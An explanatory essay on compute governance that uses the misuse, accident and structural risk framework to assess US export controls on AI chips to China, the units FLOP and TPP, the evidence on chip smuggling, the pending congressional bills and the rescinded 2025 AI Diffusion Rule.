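# Compute governance as a remedy for AI misuse, accidents and structural risk

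## The three categories of AI risk and why computing power can be governed

Compute governance means controlling computing power, or using information about it, to influence who develops or uses artificial intelligence (AI) and how. Computing power, or compute, includes both the processing used to train or run an AI model and the specialised chips that supply it. Several governments already practise some form of this. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. Proposals for further measures range from identity checks on cloud companies' customers to international limits on the largest training runs.

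Advocates have recommended compute governance against dangers that have little in common. A terrorist might use a model to design a pathogen. Developers might lose control of a powerful system without anyone intending harm. Or companies and states might compete so hard that none of them can be careful without falling behind. People who work on AI policy commonly classify these dangers as misuse, accidents and structural risks, and tend to assume that each needs its own kind of remedy. If compute governance does work against all three, the categories may matter less for policy than they seem to. But the term may also cover several different remedies that happen to involve chips. Which interpretation is more accurate depends on what the individual rules do.

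### Misuse, accidents and structure

The three categories come from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They observed that analysts usually divided AI risk into misuse and accidents, and argued that this division left out a good deal.

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. One example is making a deepfake, a realistic but synthetic video or recording, to cause political disruption. Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. It also includes loss of control over misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

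Structural risk is the risk of harm from the incentives and competition around AI, which changing one actor's behaviour would do little to reduce. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated it with the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, the timetables of Europe's railways interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but in that account they were neither misused nor faulty. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its missiles and submarines would survive a first strike to retaliate. If AI made these much easier to find, even a state with purely defensive motives would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve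 no AI at all.

The most important feature of each category for policy is its "counterfactual", meaning what somebody would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, this is a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and for accidents it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. In both cases, better behaviour by a single agent would have made a real difference. The structural perspective assumes that the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set it off. Their remedy was collective norms and institutions, which shift everyone's behaviour together. They acknowledged that this is difficult, since it takes a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines,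 and enough political strength to punish those who cross them.

A single case can fall into more than one category. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. This was an accident, and a more cautious engineer might have prevented it, but anyone in that job would have faced the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that technical fixes would not be enough unless somebody also changed the incentives. Regulators and liability law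 can do that within a country, but no authority is in a position to do it between countries.

One might infer that if the three categories of risk differ in cause, they should also differ in remedy, with restricted access for misuse, better engineering for accidents and agreements for structural risk. This goes somewhat further than Zwetsloot and Dafoe did, since they offered structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two. Not everyone accepts the three categories, either. *TASRA* (2023), for instance, sorts risks by whose actions lead to them, and whether those actors are unified and act deliberately. Still, the inference is natural, and compute governance is a good test of it because people have defended the same kind of control as a response to all three kinds of risk.

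### Why regulators look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing compute. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, as well as skilled people to combine them. Compute stands out among these because so much of the recent progress in AI has come from using more of it. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 onwards, and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, and developers made up the difference by buying many more chips. As a result, only an organisation with a great many chips can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

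Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is governable because of four properties beyond its importance, the first being that it is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre, with cooling and a heavy power supply. They calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the leading AI chip that NVIDIA released in 2022, would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Clusters have since grown much larger. By June 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). At the same rate per chip, the older ones alone would draw about 255 megawatts. Analysts can probably find most such sites on satellite images, although a determined owner could put one underground or inside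 another industrial plant. Finding out which models a site's customers are training also requires the operator to keep records and share them.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging it. And a chip that is busy with one customer's work is unavailable to others. Published data and algorithms have neither property, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

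Computing power is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory capacity and communication bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure, since the usual ones, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and vary by field.

Finally, very few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC fabricated the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML produces. NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Competitors cannot appear quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government with influence over two or three of these firms therefore has influence over almost everybody's supply, though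 this could change if the market does.

Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs and the resulting trained model on all four properties, using judgement rather than measurement.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
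| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The bottom row shows why so much of compute governance targets development rather than use. Running a single copy of a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, particularly after a developer has released the model for download or someone has stolen it. Some harms also spread beyond where the model runs. A pathogen design, for example, can circulate long after someone has switched the model off. Sastry and colleagues concluded that regulators need rules on development as well as deployment, and that compute is probably the most practical input to track.

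Because compute has these properties, control over it can give a government three capacities. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for example through reports from cloud companies on very large jobs or an international registry of chips. Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom. A government can subsidise chips for medical research, deny them to a rival, or hold a reserve to speed up or slow down the whole field. Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule. Ideas for enforcement are more speculative. They include chips that can connect at high speed only to a limited number of other chips, and a cryptographic switch that several parties must operate together to start a risky training run.

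Each of the three capacities applies to more than one category of risk. Denying chips to a criminal group changes its access, the counterfactual for misuse. Requiring a developer to report a large training run and hand over safety test results gives it a reason to be more careful, the counterfactual for accidents. For structural risk, a chip registry shared by rivals could provide the monitoring that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought any collective agreement would need. This helps explain why compute governance has three sets of defenders, though they may not want the same thing from it. Stopping a criminal group requires telling customers apart, perhaps even those using small amounts of compute, whereas an agreement between rivals can ignore small customers but fails if a major rival stays out.

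Sastry and eighteen co-authors disagreed among themselves about which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, and warned that subtle design details could decide whether a policy does good or harm on balance. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which such policies would regulate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by some of the same authors, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion about this affiliation healthy.

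### Measuring compute: FLOP and TPP

Laws on compute use two quantities that are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip capacity is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, usually measured in teraFLOP/s, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. The difference is roughly like that between distance and speed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. US export rules apply to chips, so they use a measure of chip capacity called total processing performance (TPP), which adjusts the rate for the bit length of the numbers involved.

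The legal definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of "multiply-accumulate" operations, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers it multiplies. Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length compensates for that. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that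 performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's number formats give different results, the highest one counts.

The H100, the usual yardstick, has a TPP of about 15,800. NVIDIA lists an 8-bit speed of 3,958 teraFLOP/s for the standard data-centre version, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. The legal definition allows only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at 1,979 teraFLOP/s. IFP uses this value. Multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, whereas multiplying the listed speed by 8 would give about 31,700, twice the correct figure. The 16-bit speed without sparsity is 989 teraFLOP/s, and multiplying it by 16 gives 15,824, the value in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that counts compute in H100s.

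Legal limits can then be converted into numbers of chips by division. In 2023, the main US control started at a TPP of 4,800, a little under a third of an H100's. Converting a limit on training compute also requires the length of the run. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in US policy, would occupy 20,000 H100s for about 58 days. Real runs take longer because they never reach the theoretical peak. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips could perform the same total FLOP in half the time.

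IFP pointed out that TPP can mislead when the chips being compared come from different generations, because it treats 4-bit and 8-bit work as interchangeable. By IFP's figures, NVIDIA's newer GB300 reaches 15,000 teraFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000, and 5,000 teraFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. It is equivalent to 3.8 H100s by TPP, but to only about 2.5 for a developer who trains in 8-bit format, as the leading developers mostly still did at the end of 2025, having moved on from 16-bit. TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but it moves data to and from memory about 40% faster, which matters a great deal for running models as opposed to training them.

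In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026) tracked the fastest NVIDIA data-centre chip of each year and found that 16-bit speed doubled about every 1.3 years. At that pace, a TPP limit that covers only the best chips when a government writes it will cover fairly ordinary ones a few years later, unless it is revised.

### Four questions for every case

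Knowing the units is not enough to compare one rule with another. Two rules can use the same number and do quite different things with it. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Whom does the rule cover?
2. What amount of compute triggers it?
3. What follows when something triggers it?
4. Who else must adopt it for it to work?

The answer to the third question might be a form to fill in, a safety test, or a refusal, which are different remedies even when the trigger is the same. The fourth question is closest to the structural test in Zwetsloot and Dafoe. If one government or company could adopt the rule alone and leave the danger about as large as before, the rule is at best one part of a collective remedy.

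In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some chip exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials now judge an application case by case, where before they would have presumed a refusal, if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, about 1.3 H100s, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies. Unlike most triggers in this field, these limits ease the treatment of chips that fall below them. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from US customers and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips. The buyer must screen its own remote customers to keep prohibited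 parties from getting access over the internet, so the rule depends partly on the diligence of companies in the country whose access it is meant to limit.

A rule's design may not match the reasons officials give for it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that governments use compute to limit misuse, support domestic industry and compete with other states. A single rule can attract support on all these grounds. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its chip controls in 2023, it cited misuse risks involving weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It also cited a concern about competition between states, namely China's goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The control itself consists mainly of performance limits and a list of destinations, and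 a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the same whether it is used in a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

Separating civilian from military uses would require tracking chips after they are sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what the export controls assume, which is that officials can verify who uses a chip and for what, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent compute or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. They can more directly reduce the number of advanced chips that a whole country obtains, for civilian and military purposes alike. That may be worth doing, but it is a different aim from keeping chips away from weapons designers.

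The Bureau has also cited national security and American leadership to justify both tightening and loosening chip controls. In 2023 it tied national security to American leadership in science and technology, and restricted more chips. In 2026 it cited the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and made it easier to sell the H200 to China.

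## US export controls on AI chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A company that wants to ship a chip above certain technical limits must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which publishes in advance how it will treat each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the exporter gives an unusually good reason to approve. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Otherwise most of NVIDIA's products would be exempt, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

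### How the rules work

The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that reached limits on both processing power and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The processing limit was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, and the bandwidth limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth matters because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips. NVIDIA avoided the licence requirement by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections than the restricted chips but much the same processing speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

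The October 2023 revision dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a test for performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold small chips, each a little under 4,800, for the buyer to combine. The revised rule also covered companies headquartered in China, even when they were buying for a site elsewhere.

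NVIDIA then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits. The lowest limits began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) and 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, so neither limit applied. The H100 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, but the H20 moves data to and from memory faster, which made it a good chip for running models. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that the H20 would also need a licence, and that summer it agreed to grant some licences.

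A larger concession followed in December 2025, when the Trump administration approved sales of the much faster H200 to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A licensing rule put the change into regulations in January 2026, with a new TPP limit of 21,000. AMD's MI325X falls just below the limit at about 20,900, while NVIDIA's GB300, at 60,000, still faces a presumption of denial.

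An exporter must supply nine certifications to get the easier review. Three concern US supply: the exporter must state how many chips it has already shipped to US customers, give assurance that US orders and factory capacity will not suffer, and certify that it is within the 50% cap. The cap limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of everything shipped for use in the United States since the product first went on sale there. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the cap in terms of shipments in its explanation and total processing performance (TPP) in the regulation, but the two are equivalent for a single chip model. A manufacturer that had shipped a million H200s to US customers could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap therefore rises with US sales, regardless of how Chinese buyers use the chips.

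Four more certifications concern the users. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also passes on the buyer's procedures for checking customers and a list of remote users in China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights (learned parameters) of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, this would appear to stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download.

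The last two certifications cover physical security at the buyer's site and testing by an independent American laboratory. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch to confirm the chip's processing performance, memory and connections. This testing can catch mislabelled chips, but it doesn't affect how the buyer will use the chips.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company buying H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so under the rules it has a better chance of getting the chips in China than abroad.

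### What Congress was deciding in December 2026

An agency can quickly reverse its own licensing policy, as the H200 decision showed, and by late 2026 many in Congress wanted to write the limits into law. In July, lawmakers moved to add three China-focused measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

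A scandal over NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, then increased support for the measures. US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, which the company denies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction in US Congress* (2026) reports that in November House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus in Congress for limiting chip exports. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

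Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill*, gives the fullest account of the three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.
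- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The Bureau already presumes that it will refuse Blackwell exports, so the ban would mainly change who can decide to allow them. For 18 months, no administration could allow Blackwell exports to China as the Trump administration did with the H200.

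Faisal wrote that Scott's was the last approval needed to include the bills in the defence package, and that the final text was due within days. Neither chamber had yet voted on the package. Including the bills helps their chances because the president wants the package's military spending and would find it hard to veto. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

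### Three reasons to deny China chips

Senators who agreed about the bills gave different reasons for them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening statements at the 3 December hearing. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, focused on misuse, saying she had not met a single American who thought the country should "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us". On this view, the danger is that a hostile government would deliberately use AI for weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance, so denying it chips is like denying it any other military supply. The January rule's ban on military and weapons uses reflects a version of this argument.

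Scott argued from the balance of power, describing a global race and saying there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Outside Congress, Scissors and Wong (2026) made a similar argument in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. They said Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit. In the January rule, the Bureau likewise wrote that the conditions were meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

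The third argument for export controls concerns accident risk, and here the advocates' reasoning differs from that of the rules. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, worried that interpretability, the study of what is happening inside a model, would not mature before models became extremely powerful. He argued that well-enforced export controls could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China. They could then use part of that lead to make interpretability work before going further, and still stay ahead.

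For the argument to work, export controls must first produce a lead over Chinese developers. Someone must then decide to slow down, and all the leading American companies must keep to that decision, because a company two years ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only two months ahead of another American company. Export controls on China do not require American developers to use the time gained for safety work. Amodei's company also benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, though this does not make the argument wrong.

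The second and third arguments also conflict. A lead gives the leader time for safety work only if the leader is willing to let it shrink. Someone who thinks, as Scott does, that the race will have one winner is likely to see giving up six months of that lead as reckless. Supporters of the two arguments can therefore vote for the same bill and still disagree completely about how to use the lead it produces.

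Scott's argument is structural in that it concerns relations between states, but it differs considerably from what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. They wanted institutions that would ease the pressure on everyone at once, whereas export controls are one competitor's attempt to improve its own position. The controls might still reduce the pressure if the United States gained such a large lead that it could be careful without losing it, and China stopped trying to catch up. They might equally increase the pressure if China responded by trying harder.

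### Country and chip performance as triggers

The law binds exporters, but in practice the buyer's country, including the country of its headquarters, decides a license application. Nationality is a very broad criterion for identifying dangerous users. The end-use certification in the January rule separates military buyers from civilian ones, but it relies on statements from the exporter and the buyer, and the chips can be used for many other purposes after delivery.

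Whether the rule applies depends on the performance of each chip, not on the total compute a buyer accumulates. Until January 2026, a Chinese company could in principle buy any number of chips just under the limit. Of these rules, the 50% cap comes closest to limiting a country's total compute, but it applies only to chips that qualify for the easier review.

Exports that meet the trigger are delayed or refused. This suits the first two justifications reasonably well, since a country with fewer chips has less capacity for both military and civilian AI. It has little to do with accidents. An exporter does not have to show that the buyer tests its models for dangerous behaviour or could shut one down if something went wrong, and excellent safety practices do not count in a Chinese developer's favour. A developer in California needs no export licence, even if it is reckless.

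Whether the controls work also depends on other governments. The Netherlands and Japan have to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, or China can use it to make substitutes for the chips it cannot buy. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which Scott named as places where Chinese developers were using American chips remotely, have to be willing to prevent diversion. In January 2025, the Biden administration responded by extending chip limits to most of the world, with caps for many countries, but the next administration soon announced that it would rescind the rule. The MATCH Act is meant to get allies to join the controls by setting them a deadline. The controls do not require China's cooperation, which makes them much easier to adopt than a treaty but also gives China a strong reason to undermine them.

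### Evidence on the effects

Smuggling is the most direct test of whether the controls keep chips out of China, and estimates suggest that many still get in. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been H100s, they would have filled seven clusters of 20,000, each able to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months at peak speed. In practice, smugglers supply a mix of chip models to scattered buyers. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted NVIDIA chips had reached China in the three months after the US government tightened the rules on the H20.

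NVIDIA long denied that diversion was happening, but at the December hearing its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He did not say how many. He testified that he had learned in 2024 of the government's investigation into Megaspeed, and that NVIDIA later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. NVIDIA put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Huang maintained that NVIDIA follows the export rules but cannot control where its chips go in the supply chain. If the manufacturer cannot tell where its chips end up, it is hard to see how the Bureau could tell from licence applications.

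Even with smuggling, China appears to have far less AI compute than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that, as of March 2025, about 75% of the computing performance in its database of large AI clusters was in the United States and about 15% was in China. The paper estimated that the database covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their clusters, so China's true share could be different.

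Domestic production has not closed the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. This is not much more than the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024, which suggests that smuggling provided a substantial part of China's supply. IFP reported at the end of 2025 that Huawei did not plan to have a chip equal to the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

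IFP also estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on the number format. Unrestricted H200 exports would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, but actual sales have not come close to the level this estimate assumes. According to Faisal, by December 2026 NVIDIA had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

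The effect on Chinese models is smaller than these ratios might suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. China did this with perhaps a fifth of America's compute, possibly in part because copying a result takes fewer resources than reaching it first. Chinese developers also had H800s, H20s, smuggled chips and rented ones, so the seven-month lag does not show what a complete ban would achieve. The controls may also not be what caused the lag, though Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

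Seven months is rather short for the lead-time argument. It is about half the low end of the lead Amodei hoped for, and developers would have to use up some of it before they could be sure how long it was.

### Decoupling and the race

Critics of the controls say that they push China to build its own chip industry, and that the United States will then lose both the Chinese market and its leverage. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's CEO, has argued this for years. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. NVIDIA had billions of dollars at stake, but the mechanism is plausible, since a ban on foreign chips gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have preferred NVIDIA. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar reasoning in July 2025 to defend sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip, saying that the aim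 was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers addicted to American technology.

One reply is that China set out to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022 and would have continued anyway. Another is that ambition is not enough to build the industry. Huawei's output in 2025 was limited by the capacity of Chinese factories, which lack ASML's most advanced machines. This second reply is strong for the next few years but weaker for the 2030s. It also makes equipment controls at least as important as chip controls, because a country that cannot buy chips but can buy the machines to make them will eventually be able to make its own.

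The related worry that denying China chips intensifies the race is harder to settle. A government that believes its rival is trying to keep it permanently behind has less reason to trust that rival in safety talks and more reason to cut corners to catch up. Supporters of the controls can answer that selling chips also fuels the race by helping the second-placed competitor catch up, and that a close contest is usually more dangerous than a lopsided one. Both effects are probably real. Their relative size depends on how Chinese leaders interpret American intentions, and speeches like Scott's in December, about slamming the door and throwing away the key, can only encourage them to see those intentions as hostile.

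### Compute as a stand-in for weapons

Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise the controls on different grounds in *The LLM Mirage*. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into building it, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. They argue that US policy never defined the "weaponisation" it was supposed to prevent, and that compute, which was easy to measure, gradually turned from a proxy for the harm into the objective.

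The best evidence that chip controls miss some military uses of AI comes from weapons that need very little compute. The Ukrainian military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on NVIDIA Jetson Orin boards that are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H100. A Chinese dataset called *Zhousidun* is meant to train a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. This kind of object detection depends far more on good images than on a large computing cluster. A limit set at the level of an H100, or even an H20, would not affect either example.

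Gupta and Reddie add that a rule without a defined harm is easy to bargain away. When the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports, it cited burdens on industry and diplomacy and did not discuss which weapons the rule might have stopped. They saw the H200 approval as another negotiation over commercial interests, in which "security" was attached to whatever threshold was convenient. The January rule partly supports this view, since its cap protects American customers' supply and is not derived from any estimate of military danger. The rule does name the weapons uses it prohibits, so the harm is not entirely undefined, but it does not explain how a TPP of 21,000 relates to those uses.

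Gupta and Reddie propose replacing compute limits with a definition of weaponisation based on intent and demonstrated capability, measured by regularly updated tests that cover data and algorithms as well as compute. This would describe the danger better but be much harder to enforce at a border. A customs officer can read the model number on a chip but cannot tell from it what the eventual user intends, and a foreign military is unlikely to submit its targeting software for testing. Gupta and Reddie themselves observe that agencies settled on compute because intent and use are so hard to measure.

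They also cite DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as advanced models that Chinese companies trained on chips the export rules allowed. This example is less persuasive than the drones, because R1 was built on V3, which was trained on H800s. Those chips were nearly as good as H100s and were legal only because of the interconnect loophole that the Bureau closed in 2023. DeepSeek was efficient, but its success is as much evidence that the limit was badly drawn as that compute is irrelevant.

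The critique most weakens the claim that chip controls keep AI out of weapons in general. It is less effective against the narrower claim that the controls restrict the few military and intelligence uses that need frontier models or enormous numbers of copies running at once. The argument from national power is largely unaffected because it doesn't depend on any particular weapon. A government that wants its rival to have less AI of every kind can reasonably use total compute as its measure, provided it admits that this is its aim.

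## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and its rescission

Chinese companies can get around controls on exports to China by going through almost any other country. They were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and renting computing power from data centres abroad, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country, the buyer and the quantity. It also placed the first American export controls on trained AI models.

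Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it never enforced it. The rule remains a useful case because it used access to chips to influence where developers could train frontier models, and because officials defended it as a way to reduce both misuse and structural risk.

### Three groups of countries

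The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), favoured the United States and eighteen allies, among them Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of these countries could buy unlimited chips for use in any of them without a licence. It needed only a one-time certificate in which it promised, among other things, not to pass the chips on to outsiders without permission. At the other extreme, licence applications for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, still faced a presumption of denial.

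Every other country fell into a middle group. As Gibson Dunn pointed out, this put members of NATO and the European Union, along with Israel and Singapore, in the same category as countries that US officials had long considered likely smuggling routes. In the US government's view, none of these countries had yet adopted strong enough controls of their own on chips and access to computing power.

Whether a company needed a licence depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it was building. A Polish company needed one to build a large data centre in Germany, but a German company did not.

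Small buyers in the middle group could each get 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence under a low-volume exception. The Bureau counted purchases by ultimate owner, so a company could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. Larger buyers could apply for a licence, which officials would presume to approve until their country had used up its allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse after that. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could have its country's allocation raised by up to 100%.

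A company that ran data centres could apply for an approved status that exempted it from individual licences. Only companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could get "universal" approval, which covered data centres almost anywhere. Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" approval, which covered one country at a time and had a ceiling that rose every quarter until 2027.

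Dividing these limits by the H100's TPP of about 15,824 shows how many chips they allowed.

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, one buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National allocation after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Company with national approval, start of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
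| Company with national approval, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The rule gave India the same national allocation as Iceland, 50,000 H100s over three years. That is not much for a large country, since xAI alone had four times as many chips of that generation in one cluster by June 2025. Because the limits were set in processing performance, the allocation would have covered only about 13,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB300s.

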